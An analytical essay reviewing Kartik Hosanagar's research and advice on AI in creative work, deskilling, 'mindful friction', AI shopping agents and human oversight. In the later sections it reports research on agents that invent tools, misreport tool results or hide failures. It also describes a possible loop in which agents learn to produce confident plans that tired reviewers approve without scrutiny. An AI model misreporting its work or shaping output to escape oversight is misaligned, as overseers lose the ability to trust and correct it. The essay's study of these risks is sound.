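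Li and colleagues suggest why human input works at both the start and the end of the process. When AI revised a story, it mostly reworded and elaborated, so the events in a human plan tended to survive. Human revisers more often removed events or changed what they meant. In one all-human relay, a draft about a young man asleep on a bench turned into a story about an AI becoming conscious. When a person revises last, changes this large stay in the final story.

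Hosanagar and R. R. Salas also tested whether AI could help choose ideas without reducing their diversity, in an experiment modelled on the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest. People worked alone, with AI generating captions, with AI selecting among their own captions, or with AI doing both. AI increased the number and average quality of the captions, most of all when it did both. According to the article's text, AI generation reduced the captions' diversity, while AI selection kept it comparable to that of human-only work.

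The article's chart has a less favourable description, in which AI in generation, selection or both "progressively increases homogeneity". The two accounts could both be true if selection increased homogeneity too little to matter, but the article gives no sample size or effect sizes, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists the study as an unpublished working paper. Selection could plausibly narrow the results too, because if fifty teams use the same model to pick the funniest caption, it may favour the same kind of joke each time.

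Experiments with graphic designers support nearly the opposite division of labour. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports a laboratory experiment in which AI made both design students and novices much more creative at the ideas stage. AI also helped the novices turn their ideas into finished designs. But at that stage the design students who used it took 57 percent longer than those who did not, and their work was no more creative. A field experiment with professional designers and a more advanced AI tool again found gains at the ideas stage and inefficiency afterwards.

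Those results suggest that an experienced designer should use AI for ideas and do the execution alone. However, the study assessed how novel, relevant and complex each design was, but not how much the designs resembled one another. Both findings can be true, because AI suggestions may improve one designer's poster and still make a hundred designers' posters more alike.

### Whether stronger models change the results

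ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, but Hosanagar and Ahn argue that better models should change the absolute results more than the comparison between designs. The later experiments support this for diversity but not for quality. In the study by Li and colleagues, raters gave all-AI stories an average of 5.10 for creativity and all-human stories 4.35, and adding a human planner did not significantly change the AI score. Dong and Yakura found that AI-supplied ideas generally raised the ratings of individual writers' metaphors. The February 2025 headline in Hosanagar's newsletter, "Human exclusion from creative tasks worsens quality and worker satisfaction", may therefore be out of date on quality.

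Newer models have not yet solved the diversity problem. Dong and Yakura tried to replace their human writers with AI personas that shared the real participants' age, education, first language and other characteristics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the three models they tried, reached 75.3 percent of the diversity of people working without AI. Its metaphors were more alike than those of the people who took ideas from AI. Raising the models' randomness helped up to a point. At the highest setting, GPT-4o mini produced more varied text, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

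These tests make it unlikely that the convergence was peculiar to ChatGPT 3.5. But they used simulated writers, so they don't show how much variety people would keep when working with a newer model, and companies have released stronger models since.

### Better for each writer, worse for the group

The article's other two studies concern the conflict between what helps one person and what helps a group. For *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2023) asked people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of the writers get up to five ideas from AI. Readers found the AI-assisted stories better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was already less creative, but those stories were more similar to one another.

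Hosanagar and his co-authors call this a social dilemma. A writer who submits a story to a magazine improves her chances by taking an idea from AI, but if every writer does so, the editor receives competent stories with similar plots. No single writer causes the problem or gains by holding back, so a freelancer has little reason to follow the advice to come up with ideas before using AI. An editor or manager who sees the whole collection does have a reason to follow it.

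Boussioux and Lane (2023) found a similar trade-off in business ideas. They ran a public challenge for ways to reuse waste and had 300 evaluators each judge 13 of the 234 human and AI solutions. One person working with GPT-4 often beat the human crowd on overall quality, strategic viability, and financial and environmental value. The crowd did better on novelty, with entries such as interlocking bricks made from foundry dust and waste plastic. But when the person told GPT-4 after each answer to tackle a different problem in a different way, evaluators rated its individual ideas about as novel as the crowd's.

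An earlier experiment, which the four authors do not cite, suggests the opposite about diversity. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023) showed people example ideas, some of them from AI, before asking for their own. They concluded that AI ideas may increase collective diversity without making individuals more creative. The results may differ because these participants saw AI ideas in a shared, changing pool that included earlier participants' submissions, while Doshi and Hauser's writers could take a starting point straight from the AI. Whether AI narrows a group's ideas probably depends on whether it adds to the existing sources or replaces them.

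### Advice on organising creative work

Hosanagar and his co-authors advise teams to sketch ideas or outlines before using AI. Their example is Ghostwriter, a tool at the video game company Ubisoft that drafts short lines for minor characters. Scriptwriters define the character and situation first, then choose and edit the lines. People therefore work at both the start and the end of the process, which fits the relay experiment better than a rule that only the beginning matters. The article also recommends requiring employees to submit their own ideas before they consult AI, partly to protect their skills.

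How much creativity a firm should give up for variety depends on what it needs. A studio that wants one good script has less reason to make that trade than a publisher filling a catalogue. Li and colleagues put creativity and diversity on a common scale and compared weighted totals of the two. Human review did best when diversity had less than about 20 percent of the weight, human planning when it had between about 20 and 50 percent, and human revision when it had more.

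The article next recommends varying the prompts, for example by asking a model to argue against an idea or to reason step by step before it answers. The waste-reuse challenge supports this. But when Li and colleagues assigned different personas to the AI or increased its randomness, its stories became more diverse, though they remained more alike than people's.

Hosanagar and his co-authors also suggest using several models, or giving AI agents different roles. Colgate-Palmolive uses one system to find unmet needs in consumer data, another to generate product concepts and a third to simulate customers' reactions. The example does not show that this arrangement produces more varied products. Li and colleagues cite research finding that models from different companies tend to behave alike, so adding a second model may increase variety less than adding a second person.

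All of this advice depends on the variety being worth keeping. In the experiments, every loss of diversity counts as a harm. "Not All Creativity Is Worth Saving", the title of Hosanagar's July 2025 podcast episode with the advertising executive David Droga, is a reasonable challenge to that. An online shop that needs a thousand accurate product descriptions loses little if they all sound alike. Hosanagar and Ahn concede that Human Confirmation may suit routine, repetitive tasks that give people no satisfaction.

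It is hard to decide in advance which ideas a firm can do without. Hosanagar and his co-authors recall that the Post-it Note came from an adhesive its makers had considered a failure.

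## Advice on skills, AI agents and human control

Hosanagar wants people to come up with ideas before they use AI, partly to keep ideas varied and partly to prevent deskilling. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. In late 2025 he titled a newsletter post "AI is Deskilling you. Here's How to prevent It". In a 2026 management article, he, Doshi, Hauser and Boussioux propose a remedy for firms called "mindful friction", small obstacles that stop employees from passively accepting whatever AI produces.

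The version in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives two examples. A firm could require a team to submit its own options before consulting AI, or to justify choosing an idea that AI suggested. The first requirement makes people practise coming up with ideas, while the second only makes them practise judging ideas, and AI could also write the justification.

Hosanagar and his co-authors also give a commercial reason. Once every firm has AI, the time it saves no longer gives any of them an advantage. Firms then have to compete on what their people add, and people who have handed their core creative tasks to AI will have less to add.

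### The evidence that AI use weakens skills

The main evidence they cite is a school experiment that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in three groups. One group used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. All the students then took an exam, without AI, on the material they had practised.

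Knowledge at Wharton reports that during practice, the GPT Base group did 48 percent better than the control group and the GPT Tutor group did 127 percent better. In the exam, the GPT Base group did 17 percent worse than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. The GPT Base group probably did worse because its members had let the software solve the practice problems and had not learned the mathematics.

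Anyone who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tools worked. An employer who sees only AI-assisted work could make the same mistake. Asking employees may not help, because the students who used AI, even the strongest, overestimated how much they had learned.

Hosanagar and his co-authors write that guardrails "eliminated this penalty", which fits the exam scores. But the GPT Tutor students did far better than the control group during practice and no better in the exam, so the safeguards prevented harm without adding measurable learning. GPT Tutor restricted the AI's answers but let students use it immediately, whereas Hosanagar's proposed rule that employees submit their own ideas first delays their use of AI without restricting its answers. A closer workplace equivalent of GPT Tutor would be a tool that questions an employee about a problem before offering a draft.

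A newer and much larger study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tracked 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months, during which they took up AI at different times. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and the time they spent on homework fell by 30 percent, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores fell by 18 percent in high school entrance exams and 24 percent in college entrance exams, and the full loss took about two years to appear. The study did not assign AI use at random, so some students may have started using it because they were already losing interest in school. If the delay is real, though, a firm that tries AI for a few months could badly underestimate its effect on skills.

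Students are still acquiring skills that most employees already have, so an example from medicine in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* is closer to Hosanagar's warning. After endoscopists had worked with AI that helps them spot growths, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop, and spotting a growth by eye is a different skill from thinking of a plot or a product.

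Trained adults also seem to hand whole tasks to AI as readily as students do. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a Turkish private school chain. Alp Sungu, who worked on this study and on the mathematics experiment, thinks the teachers may have had AI produce homework and lesson plans "with very minimal interaction", and that the material was not good enough as a result. This is evidence that the teachers' work was poor, but it doesn't yet show that they lost skill.

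### What friction costs

Friction slows people down, and speed is much of what firms want from AI. Hosanagar's story-writing experiment is reassuring because letting students come up with and outline the story took no longer than the other ways of working with AI. But every student in that experiment had to keep working until the story was finished. A firm that leaves the whole job to AI saves most of the employee's time, and it loses that saving if it requires human ideas first.

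A rule that makes people wait before using AI does more harm when they are short of time. TIME (2026) reports that researchers at the universities of Chicago and Toronto gave people a task that required document analysis and critical argument. When participants had too little time, access to AI from the start improved their performance.

How often the rule applies also matters. Twenty minutes of unaided thinking at the start of a month-long advertising campaign adds little time, but requiring it before each of a thousand product descriptions would add more than 300 hours to protect a skill the firm may not need.

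Hosanagar's Wharton colleague Shiri Melumad thinks it "should be very easy" for firms to build some friction into their in-house AI tools, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*. The software is probably easy to write, but it is harder to get employees to keep using it when an ordinary chatbot on their phones will answer straight away.

The commercial argument for friction is also weaker than it looks. Even when every firm has fast AI and speed no longer wins clients, a slow firm can still lose them. A design agency that takes three days when its rivals take one needs clients who will pay for originality. The benefits of friction take time to appear, and another firm may get them. An agency that spends two years making junior designers sketch without AI benefits little if they then leave for a competitor.

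### When AI does the shopping

In March 2025 Hosanagar published "LLMs as AGI: Problems and Solutions" in the newsletter, with the summary line "Are we asking LLMs to do too much?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could handle almost any intellectual task a person can. The question suggests some doubt about using language models for everything, but neither it nor the title mentions a specific limit that later progress could have overcome.

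Since then, companies have turned language models into agents, but reliability is still a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that invent non-existent tools, misreport what a real tool returned or conceal their failures. It also cites research in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made errors with tools worse.

Hosanagar wrote about shopping in an early-2026 post, "When AI Becomes the Customer". It opens with his search for a pomodoro timer, which divides work into short timed blocks. He typed a simple query into Atlas, ChatGPT's browser, and got recommendations along with products, many from Walmart, shown with pictures and prices.

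He explained how this works in a talk to marketers, which the Marketing Science Institute's *Marketing to AI* (2026) summarises. The AI first retrieves sources, such as shops' own pages, reviews, marketplaces and affiliate sites. It extracts short passages about the products, compares them and builds a shortlist. An agent can then complete the purchase. If a brand is missing from the retrieved sources, rewriting its product page won't help.

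Sellers therefore have to persuade software that reads text, often text they did not write. Many already pay for generative engine optimisation, which aims to get a brand into AI answers. Hosanagar thinks most of it is ordinary search engine optimisation under a new name, in which firms check where they appear and then publish more content. He built a system that identifies which words in a product description most affect the AI's choice and tests small changes to them, with strict rules on truthfulness and how much text can change. Across many product categories, changing a few words meaningfully increased how often AI recommended a brand, especially if the brand was not already ranked first.

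He advises sellers to state clearly what a product does and who it is for, so an agent can easily extract the facts. They should test the questions that different kinds of buyers ask, and work with review sites and marketplaces on how those sites describe the product. He tells them to expect rivals to do the same and to rely on claims that others can verify.

The institute's summary gives no figures for the improvement. The result is also uncomfortable for shoppers, because if a few words can change a recommendation while the product stays the same, the recommendation depends partly on how well the seller has studied the AI. Sellers as a group may gain little, since only one product can be ranked first, and each could have to pay for optimisation just to keep its place. Hosanagar also has a financial interest, because his company Bodhium Labs stands to benefit if sellers decide they need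 expert help with AI agents.

Other researchers' tests suggest the advice will be hard to apply. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different AI models gave the same products very different market shares, so wording that works on one model may fail on another. Another Wharton group reported roughly 26,000 tests in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*. Agents made consistent recommendations when they saw only the product page, but after adding other material, the group called agentic shopping "complicated and contingent". This fits Hosanagar's caveat that much depends on sources the seller does not control.

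Events in 2026 mostly bore out his forecast that AI would act as a customer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 23 percent of consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025, though in many of those cases a person may still have placed the order. In July, Stefano Puntoni, who co-directs Wharton Human-AI Research with Hosanagar, called 2026 "the takeoff year for personal agents". Wharton Executive Education (2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent the dates and budget for a flight to Seoul and lets it compare airlines and pay. By October, Mousicos (2026) took the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that consumers wanted agents that buy things, writing in *Agentic AI*.

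Retailers were less keen. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), and in March a federal judge in California temporarily stopped the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping tool on Amazon. A seller whose best product description is on a site that blocks agents may have to publish it elsewhere.

Hosanagar's advice to sellers leaves open whose interests the agent serves. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne describes MIT research comparing two kinds of agent. Platforms provide "bowling-shoe" agents, which are as convenient as rented shoes but may favour the platform's own products and never show a competitor's. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user and works across shops. Peyman Shahidi, one of the researchers, expects the outcome to depend on what firms build, what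 access they grant and which kinds of access regulators protect.

### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 Hosanagar was concerned about people whom algorithms judge, such as defendants and job applicants. His recent advice is mostly about how people and AI should divide work. His focus may have shifted from rights and regulation to workflows and management, but this is an inference, because he does not describe his work that way in the article, the talk or the newsletter's titles.

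Hosanagar's focus has shifted away from the people whom algorithms judge, and none of the current research topics in his CommerceNext biography is about them. Mindful friction protects employees who use AI. It might help a job applicant a little if the recruiter has to form an opinion before seeing the software's score, but it gives the applicant no explanation and no way to appeal.

His shopping advice shows the change more clearly. A small manufacturer whose product an agent leaves off the shortlist is in much the same position as the babysitter in his 2019 essay, because someone else's algorithm has judged them both. In 2019 he wanted the algorithm's makers to explain and audit it, but now he advises the seller to audit the AI from outside and adjust the wording. A babysitter could hardly have done that, though a company with a marketing budget can.

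Regulation was never Hosanagar's main remedy, so the claim that he has moved away from it is less convincing. In 2019 he wanted technology companies to adopt his principles themselves, and he warned against very strict rules. He already treated user control as a matter of design, though his focus has since shifted from how companies build products to how they organise jobs.

His recent silence on regulation is only weak evidence that he has changed his mind. No post or episode title in the newsletter's archive from August 2024 to July 2025 mentions it, and he takes no position on it in the 2026 article or the talk's summary. But both are aimed at managers and marketers rather than lawmakers. His June 2025 podcast episode with the New York Times reporter Cade Metz was about the people and companies behind modern AI, a subject close to his earlier concern about the power of technology firms.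 His CommerceNext biography still describes him as the first person to propose an AI bill of rights.

He has also changed his view of when people should step in. In his 2019 examples, the person reacts to something the algorithm has done, as when a passenger overrides a self-driving car or a user reports a false story, whereas under mindful friction the person acts before the algorithm does.

### Whether people can still oversee AI agents

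People may find it harder to react to what AI has done the more they use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise their objection to human oversight as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their objection builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less its operators practise, and the worse prepared they are to take over when something unusual happens.

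Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse. A person who gives an agent a job also has to supervise it, approve its steps and foresee what could go wrong, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. After enough requests for approval, people stop looking closely at what they approve. They also tend to see the agent's proposal before forming their own opinion, which biases their judgement towards it.

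They add that training could reinforce the problem if developers treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. Tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training would favour such plans, which would then get even less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Their position paper draws on other people's research and includes no experiment showing that the loop occurs.

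The objection is a serious problem for the "human in the loop" that Hosanagar proposed in 2019. Experiments on algorithm aversion had already suggested that a very small amount of control is enough to make people accept an algorithm. If using the system also weakens their skills, they could keep trusting it and approving its output after they can no longer tell when it is wrong.

Mindful friction addresses part of this. Having users submit their own options first is close to what Mitchell and colleagues call a pre-commitment mechanism, in which users record their view before they see the agent's. This makes users less likely to adopt the agent's answer by default and leaves a record for later comparison. Having users justify an AI suggestion resembles another proposal from Mitchell and colleagues, to ask users at important moments what evidence would change their minds.

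If people plan and AI drafts, people practise only planning. An editor who never writes a draft may slowly get worse at judging one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Hosanagar's article does not recommend either practice.

Friction at the start also gives users little control over an agent that then takes fifty steps on its own. A traveller can write down which flight she would choose, but she can't record an opinion about every database the agent searches. For such cases, Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do without permission and requiring an explicit check before any consequential action. For example, a shopping agent could search freely but would have to stop before paying.

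They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to show a firm whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Hosanagar assumed in 2019 that reviewers would. These tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results in performance reviews.

One reply to the objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The Chinese school data also show little sign of quick adaptation, since the full loss in entrance exams took about two years to emerge. Another reply is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on users' approval can't produce them if users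 approve without looking.

Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. They want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking and to reward good oversight. Hosanagar and his co-authors recommend friction of this kind but don't suggest any change to how firms measure or pay employees. If employees with a daily quota must submit three ideas before opening the chatbot, they may type three bad ones.
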